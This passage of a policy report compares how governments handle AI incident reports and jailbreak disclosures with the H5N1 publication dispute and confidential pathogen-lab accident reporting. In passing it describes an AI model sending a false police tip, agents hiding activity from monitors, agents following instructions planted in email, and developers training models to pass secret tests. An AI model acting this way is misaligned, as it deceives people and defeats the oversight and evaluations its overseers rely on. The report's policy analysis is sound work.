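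A requirement to report "immediately" needs a starting point. Hoefer describes another Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October, a short delay after detection but more than two months after the event. Demanding speed also makes engineers more likely to send raw logs with the exploits still in them. Michael could reduce that risk by asking for a first notice as short as California's.

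The day after that meeting, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits or oversight its operator set, even if no outsider is harmed. It also covers near misses, which California's law mostly leaves out. Its ten practices include preserving evidence, coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly.

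Actions directed by an attacker don't count as a control incident. The practices would apply if Larch hid its activity from a monitor on its own initiative, but not if it followed instructions an attacker had planted in an email. Engineers often can't tell which happened until they read the logs they should preserve under the practices. With a single entry point for all incidents, they wouldn't have to choose a reporting route before they know the cause.

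### Liability and the November guidance

The task force changed its tone on 12 November, when, according to an unnamed official, its leaders advised agencies at a White House meeting to limit companies' regulatory liability for 12 months or longer. The stated reason was that existing standards for taking action might discourage companies from sharing information. The Chinese news site 金融界 reported this in *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026). Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, which misdates the meeting, adds that Michael discussed continuing work with companies on standard reporting protocols. Neither report reproduces any written guidance, so the evidence for the November advice is what one official told the press.

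A White House memo dated 7 December followed, though it concerns cybersecurity in general. It told regulators to "immediately review" their policies on vulnerabilities, incidents and reporting and to encourage companies to share information voluntarily, according to Geller (2026), in *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*. Stan (2026), in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat*, reports that the memo covers incidents that companies have no legal duty to disclose, and that companies must still fix the flaws they report. Agencies have been told to propose ways of easing liability, but this is not a promise that a particular AI company can rely on. Michael has also threatened to use export controls if developers do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI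 Labs Don’t Cooperate*.

Relief from liability could make reports more candid. Hoefer points out that a report explaining what failed, and when engineers knew about it, is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as it is to someone preventing the next failure. But liability relief protects only the reporter, and more candid reports are likely to contain more hazardous detail.

### Classification, records requests and onward sharing

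No published rule covers whether reports sent through Michael's process will be classified, who may request them or where officials may send them. Until one does, developers have to work this out from general law.

A company's own report would normally arrive unclassified, although any nuclear-weapons data in it would already be Restricted Data. Officials could classify their own analysis of the report. Otherwise, whether the government can withhold the report from the public depends on the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts classified material, material that another law protects, and confidential commercial information. The Act has no general exemption for dangerous information. Agencies used to withhold some security details under an exemption for internal personnel rules, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in 2011 in a case about maps of a naval explosives store.

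A jailbreak that Larch's developer volunteered would probably qualify as confidential commercial information. One from an independent researcher might not, since the researcher may have no commercial interest in it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers better protection, because it shields companies from liability for sharing threat information and exempts what they share from records requests. Its definition of threat information includes methods of defeating a security control, which arguably covers a jailbreak.

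That law has continued through temporary extensions. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*, reported on 2 November that 35 industry groups wanted Congress to renew it before the latest extension ran out in December. Geller still described its expiry as a future risk on 8 December, although Stan wrote that the protections had lapsed in January. If Congress lets the law expire, developers will lose protection for the contents of new reports and a defence against lawsuits.

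Further sharing within the government is harder to trace. Staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, one of the bodies behind the October practices, have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The Freedom of Information Act covers the Commerce Department but not the president's closest advisers, whose records fall under a separate law that keeps them closed for years. A report could therefore be open to a records request at the Commerce Department but not at the White House. Informal reporting also makes it difficult to keep a list of who has read a hazardous detail, which investigators would need after a leak.

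NIST may eventually fill some of these gaps. In November it published findings from a workshop with more than 400 participants, and its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists incident information sharing as an area for future work.

### A proposal from 2024

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, had proposed a more orderly system two years earlier. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), O'Brien, Ee and colleagues recommended that Congress assign one government coordinator to receive reports about dangerous AI capabilities from developers, outside testers and government evaluators. The coordinator would pass each report to the agencies best placed to prepare a defence, such as health officials for a biological capability. They also recommended that Congress clarify the legal position of people who report.

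The proposal borrows from how software flaws are handled, but it covers what a model can do, even if nothing has gone wrong. Under it, a developer that found its new model unexpectedly good at planning attacks on power grids would report this before release. The federal reporting routes of 2026 are triggered by flaws and incidents, so the developer could use them to report such a finding only after an agent or an attacker had used the capability in some way.

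A coordinator could also separate the hazardous detail from the warning. Health officials deciding whether to stock more of a treatment need to know the kind of threat, how much a model helps and how soon others will have similar models, but they do not need the prompt. The coordinator's files would attract thieves, as any central store of reports would, but a single coordinator could keep one record of who had received what, which would be hard with several overlapping reporting routes.

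### Secrecy about the process

The June order also set up voluntary testing of new models before release. It requires confidentiality and protection against insiders when developers give the government access, as quoted in NTD's *Trump Signs AI ‘Cyber Defense’ Executive Order* (2026). The administration finished its framework for the tests in August but has not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In early November, The Information reported that officials were refusing to release information about the framework.

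Some of that secrecy protects against harm. To test whether a model provides weapons designs, evaluators need questions and correct answers that only cleared people should see. A developer that knew the exact questions could also train its model to pass the test. Even the pass mark might reveal to a hostile government what American officials can detect.

An attacker would learn almost nothing useful from published rules on who runs the tests, how long they keep the results, which agencies receive them and how a developer can appeal. Withholding these rules makes it harder for a developer to decide what it can safely send, and for anyone else to tell whether officials are protecting a secret or avoiding debate.

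The Department of Energy keeps nuclear weapons designs secret, but the definition of Restricted Data, the grounds for refusing a clearance and the regulations on declassification are all public. The department has also published a list of the nuclear facts it has declassified since 1946. A developer that finds a bomb design in Larch's answers can therefore look up the rules that apply to it, but has no such rules to look up when it sends an ordinary jailbreak to Michael's office.

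## Pathogen research: the H5N1 papers and confidential laboratory accident reports

US law makes nuclear-weapons data secret as soon as someone produces it, but biology has no such rule. Under a 1985 presidential directive, the government generally either classifies the basic research it funds or leaves scientists free to publish it. In 2011, officials wanted a middle course for two papers on bird flu, in which the public would read a censored version and selected scientists would get the rest. The plan failed within months. The government has had much longer experience with confidential reports of accidents in pathogen laboratories, from which it publishes mostly annual totals.

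### The plan to publish without the methods

By 2011, H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Ron Fouchier, at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, at the University of Wisconsin, each altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use to judge how flu might spread in humans. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

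The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of experts that advises the US government, reviewed both manuscripts that autumn. According to its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board considered the main finding important because nobody had known whether H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, but it thought the details would enable others to make such a virus. It recommended publishing the papers without the details that someone could directly misuse, accepting what Bostrom calls the idea hazard while trying to limit the data hazard.

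The government passed this advice to the journals as a non-binding request on 20 December 2011. CIDRAP News' *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011) called the step unprecedented. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded the research, said officials were working on a way to give the full details to scientists with a legitimate need.

Fouchier's team defended the research in *Restricted Data on Influenza H5N1 Virus Transmission* (2012). Advice to governments had assumed that a version of H5N1 able to spread between people would probably be milder, but the team said no scientific evidence supported this. If the virus could start to spread through the air without becoming much milder, countries would have to plan for far more hospital patients and deaths. This possibility made the research valuable to health officials, but it also made the methods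 dangerous.

Other scientists objected to the censorship. Vincent Racaniello, a virologist at Columbia University, told the science writer Carl Zimmer that a scientific paper exists so that others can repeat the work, and that a paper without its methods makes no sense. Zimmer wrote in *Should the new flu stay secret* that the journals were undecided at first. Their editors wanted to know how responsible scientists would get the missing data, and the government could not yet tell them.

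### Why selective access never began

The World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people together in Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012 to discuss the two studies. The group preferred to see both papers published in full after a delay rather than censored and published immediately. They doubted that anyone could set up a scheme for controlling access to the removed details quickly enough.

Somebody would first have had to decide who needed the methods. Virologists who tracked H5N1 in poultry had an obvious claim, as did vaccine makers, health ministries and the technicians who compared virus samples. Nobody had agreed which organisation would hold the details, what an applicant would have to prove or who would hear an appeal. Fouchier had started with a virus from a patient in Indonesia, so if the scheme had been run from Washington, its administrators could have decided whether Indonesian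 officials were allowed to read the details.

The scheme would also have had to reach many countries quickly, because H5N1 was circulating in birds across much of Asia and in Egypt. The methods would have been hard to keep secret if enough people had received them to help all of these countries.

Disclosure and classification laws made selective access even harder. Anyone could have used the Freedom of Information Act to ask a federal agency for its copy of an unclassified manuscript, and the agency might have had no legal ground to refuse. Classifying the papers would have prevented such releases, but it would also have shut out most of the foreign scientists the scheme was meant to serve.

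US export-control rules do not cover information that researchers publish or intend to publish. Once the methods were withheld from publication, they could have lost that exemption, and sending them to a foreign health laboratory might have required a licence. The Dutch government required Fouchier to obtain an export licence even to send his revised manuscript to *Science*, and granted it in late April. *Nature*'s editor, quoted in Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, also made publication of Kawaoka's paper subject to "any outstanding regulatory or legal issues".

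These obstacles explain why selective access failed, but they don't show that the methods were safe to publish. The NSABB still wanted an access scheme after it changed its advice on the two papers. It expected that "in the very near future" scientists would produce findings that only some researchers and health officials should see. Members on both sides of the vote agreed that such a scheme was critically needed.

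### Why the board changed its advice

The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March 2012. Its members read revised manuscripts, questioned both scientists and received a classified security briefing. They also heard new, unpublished information about how H5N1 was spreading and evolving in nature.

The board voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some further scientific clarification. Its general rule was to support unrestricted publication unless someone could directly misuse the information to create a significant, near-term danger, or the risk was too great for any benefit to justify.

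| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone soon misuse Fouchier's paper? | No, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air between ferrets | Yes, because they appeared to spread through the air and to be as dangerous as the original virus |
| Would it help health officials? | Yes, it could improve the monitoring of wild viruses and the choice of vaccines | Probably not soon, because wild viruses might evolve differently and existing monitoring could not catch a highly transmissible strain in time |

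The first disagreement was factual, and the members still could not settle it after reading the same manuscript and hearing from its author. The majority also qualified its advice, saying the paper should leave out any further information that would enable someone to build a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air between mammals.

Kawaoka thought the board had come to better understand the work's public health value. CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reported that his virus also looked less alarming than early coverage had suggested, because it killed none of the ferrets.

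The lack of a working access scheme probably affected the board's decision, although the board did not give it as a reason to publish. The majority argued partly that withholding the information could damage international cooperation and leave countries less prepared for a pandemic. That argument would have been weaker if health laboratories could have obtained the methods privately. But a working scheme would not have changed the majority's finding that the revised papers gave an attacker little immediate help.

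NIH announced on 20 April that the government had accepted the board's advice. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June, six months after the request to censor them. No misuse of either paper has come to light since, but that is weak evidence that publication was safe, because a small chance of a disaster would usually pass without one.

The board's document is a useful model for a receiving body. It reports the vote, the reasons on both sides and the kind of detail that should not be published, without revealing the methods.

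### How laboratories report accidents

The Federal Select Agent Program regulates work in the US with listed dangerous pathogens and toxins, known in law as select agents. They include the anthrax bacterium, the Ebola virus and ricin. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run the programme. According to the programme, 230 institutions were registered and 8,902 people were approved to handle the agents at the end of 2024.

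To approve someone, the institution must decide that the person has a legitimate need, and the FBI must check criminal, immigration and other records. This process is much lighter than a security clearance, and in 2024 it excluded only 18 people. Approval lasts three years. It is required for handling the organisms but not for reading about them.

Laboratories must report three kinds of event immediately:

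- **Theft**: someone takes an agent without permission.
- **Loss**: the laboratory cannot account for an agent, even if it finds it later.
- **Release**: an agent escapes its main containment barrier or exposes a worker.

The laboratory must also submit Form 3, a standard report, within seven days. The form must state the agent, the quantity, the time and the exact location. For a release, it must also state the hazard, how many people may have been exposed and how the laboratory responded. Unregistered laboratories have the same duty, such as a hospital laboratory that finds a select agent in a patient's sample.

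The US Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins* bars federal agencies from releasing these notifications in response to a freedom of information request. The ban still applies if the health or agriculture department passes a notification to another federal agency. California's law gives its AI incident reports no such protection once they reach a federal agency.

Agencies cannot use the secrecy provision to withhold anything from Congress, and it does not stop them from publishing statistics. If a pathogen release threatens public health, the Health Secretary must alert the relevant authorities and, if necessary, the public.

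The ban is broader than it needs to be to keep a pathogen's location secret. The law protects only the portions of an inspection report that identify a laboratory or its pathogens, and only if an agency decides that releasing them would be dangerous, but it protects the whole of an accident notification. An official could not release an account of a torn glove in answer to a records request, even with the names of the laboratory and pathogen removed.

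### What the annual totals reveal

The programme has published annual reports since June 2016, starting with figures for 2015. In July 2026, the newest report listed on CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports* was the one for 2024. Congress also receives separate reports on thefts, losses and releases. Judicial Watch obtained the report to Congress for 2018 through a records request, and the figures in that report (Federal Select Agent Program, 2022) allow a comparison.

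| | 2018 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Thefts | 0 | 0 |
| Losses | 8 | 9 |
| Releases | 193 | 273 |

The 2024 report describes the losses in enough detail to be reassuring without naming a laboratory or a pathogen. One laboratory found its missing agent, and the other eight losses resulted from record-keeping problems, such as staff using or destroying a sample without updating the inventory.

The figure of 273 releases is easier to misread, because unregistered laboratories reported 190 of them. Taking 273 as the number of accidents in registered pathogen laboratories would overstate that number more than threefold. People in unregistered laboratories may work with a patient's sample on an open bench before they know what it contains. These laboratories accounted for 876 of the 945 people who received medical checks or treatment. None of the releases made anyone ill.

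The report does not identify the pathogens involved. It gives examples of causes, including animal bites, needle injuries and faulty protective equipment, but not the number of releases from each. It also does not explain why releases rose by 41% between 2018 and 2024. Laboratories may have had more accidents, handled more infected samples or become better at reporting.

The totals also don't show whether the same laboratory failed repeatedly. The report attributes the 945 people to 41 registered and 190 unregistered "entities". Those add up to 231, the number of releases that exposed someone, so the programme probably counted reports rather than separate institutions. If so, a reader can't distinguish 41 registered laboratories with one accident each from one laboratory with 41 accidents.

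The programme could fix this by publishing how many institutions had one release, how many had two or three, and how many had more. It would have to use broad categories, because only eight institutions are approved for the highest containment level and readers could guess which ones a small count referred to. But a figure for repeat accidents across all registered laboratories would be of almost no use to a thief.

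### Criticism of the secrecy

In August 2014, Alison Young reported in *USA TODAY* that laboratories had notified the programme of more than 1,100 incidents between 2008 and 2012. More than half led to medical checks or treatment for workers. Young got the totals from reports to Congress, but the law kept the details secret. In 2015, the newspaper found that regulators would not name laboratories facing sanctions, including some they had referred for enforcement more than once.

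Officials pointed to the 2002 bioterrorism law that created the disclosure ban. They argued that a notification shows where a dangerous pathogen is, and sometimes how the laboratory lost control of it, which could help a thief or a terrorist. This is a good reason to withhold the location of a little-known collection. It is a weaker reason when a university's scientists publish papers about the same pathogen under its name, and it does not justify permanently hiding a laboratory's repeated failures from the public.

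The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that even the programme had trouble learning from its own reports. In 2015 the Defense Department discovered that one of its laboratories had sent live anthrax, which it believed was dead, to almost 200 other laboratories over 12 years. The programme had identified ten incidents between 2003 and 2015 in which a laboratory failed to kill a pathogen completely, and the GAO found 11 more in a 2016 report. Officials had access to the full reports, but the reporting form did not single out this kind of failure, so they could not easily search for it.

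The GAO criticised the programme again in October 2017 for safety lapses and a lack of independent oversight, according to The Scientist's *Security Lapses in Handling of Deadly Pathogens*. The programme regulated laboratories belonging to the two agencies that ran it.

GAO's *High Risk Research*, published in 2026, examines how the health department reviews the risks of pathogen experiments before they begin. The department tells other federal bodies how many projects involve higher-risk pathogens and what precautions are in place, but it does not routinely tell the public. GAO found that some officials supported publishing general information about these reviews. The department neither agreed nor disagreed with GAO's recommendation to publish more.

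Disclosure has widened since Young's reports. The annual totals became public in 2016. In December 2022, Congress required the Health Secretary to tell two congressional committees about a theft, loss or release at a federal laboratory within 72 hours of hearing about it, and to update them within 14 days. The annual report to Congress must now also cover corrective action and remaining gaps in safety. Congress left the ban on releasing individual notifications in place.

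The ban leaves other laboratories with little to learn from. Most of these accidents involve ordinary hazards such as needles, animals and spills. As in aviation, an account of what went wrong is usually harmless without the names, although laboratory reports must also omit the pathogen and location. The Select Agent Program's secrecy is therefore a poor model for incident reports about an AI agent with the wrong permissions or an ignored alarm, because developers could share those reports quite safely.

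### Managed access since 2025

A pathogen protocol can't be patched, so it is more like a weapons-relevant model output, such as the answer in the invented Larch report, than like a jailbreak. However, health officials needed the H5N1 methods to know which changes to look for in wild viruses, while the Larch answer would mainly help specialists assess the danger and engineers test a filter. The strongest argument for publishing the H5N1 papers therefore hardly applies to the Larch answer. Far fewer people need to see it, which should also make selective access easier to arrange.

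Recent US policy on pathogens focuses on stopping dangerous experiments before they produce anything to publish. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) prohibits federal funding for research that makes pathogens more dangerous in specified ways and could cause serious harm to society. A new independent body must review proposals that might fall into this category. The NSABB had urged scientists and officials in 2012 to deal with such risks early, rather than when a manuscript is ready.

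The policy covers the sharing of results in much less detail. Journals should consider setting up review procedures and could examine risky manuscripts more strictly. If a journal asks, researchers must describe their precautions and any information restrictions attached to their funding. The review body must publish an annual account of its recommendations, leaving out anything that might compromise security. Fourteen years earlier, the NSABB had asked for a scheme for giving sensitive methods to selected readers, but the policy does not create one. It also does not apply to most purely computational research, although a White House office will convene a group to monitor work that combines AI and biology.

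In October 2025, Microsoft researchers Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI-designed versions of known toxins could get past the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. Before publishing, they worked privately with suppliers and software makers on a repair that improved the screening. The designs could still help an attacker, so the researchers did not publish them and arranged selective access instead.

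The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit based in Geneva, controls access to this material. It divides the material into tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the software used in the study. Applicants state who they are, where they work and what they want to do, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Approved applicants sign a usage agreement, which can include a promise of secrecy. IBBIS can release material once it is no longer dangerous, and can hand its duties to another trusted organisation if it closes.

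This settles who judges need, a question the government was still trying to answer in 2012, when the journals already had the H5N1 papers. IBBIS also has an easier task, because its applicants are mostly specialists who can wait for a committee. With a finding like Fouchier's, it might have to decide within days whether to give the methods to dozens of health ministries, each wanting to share them with its own laboratories.
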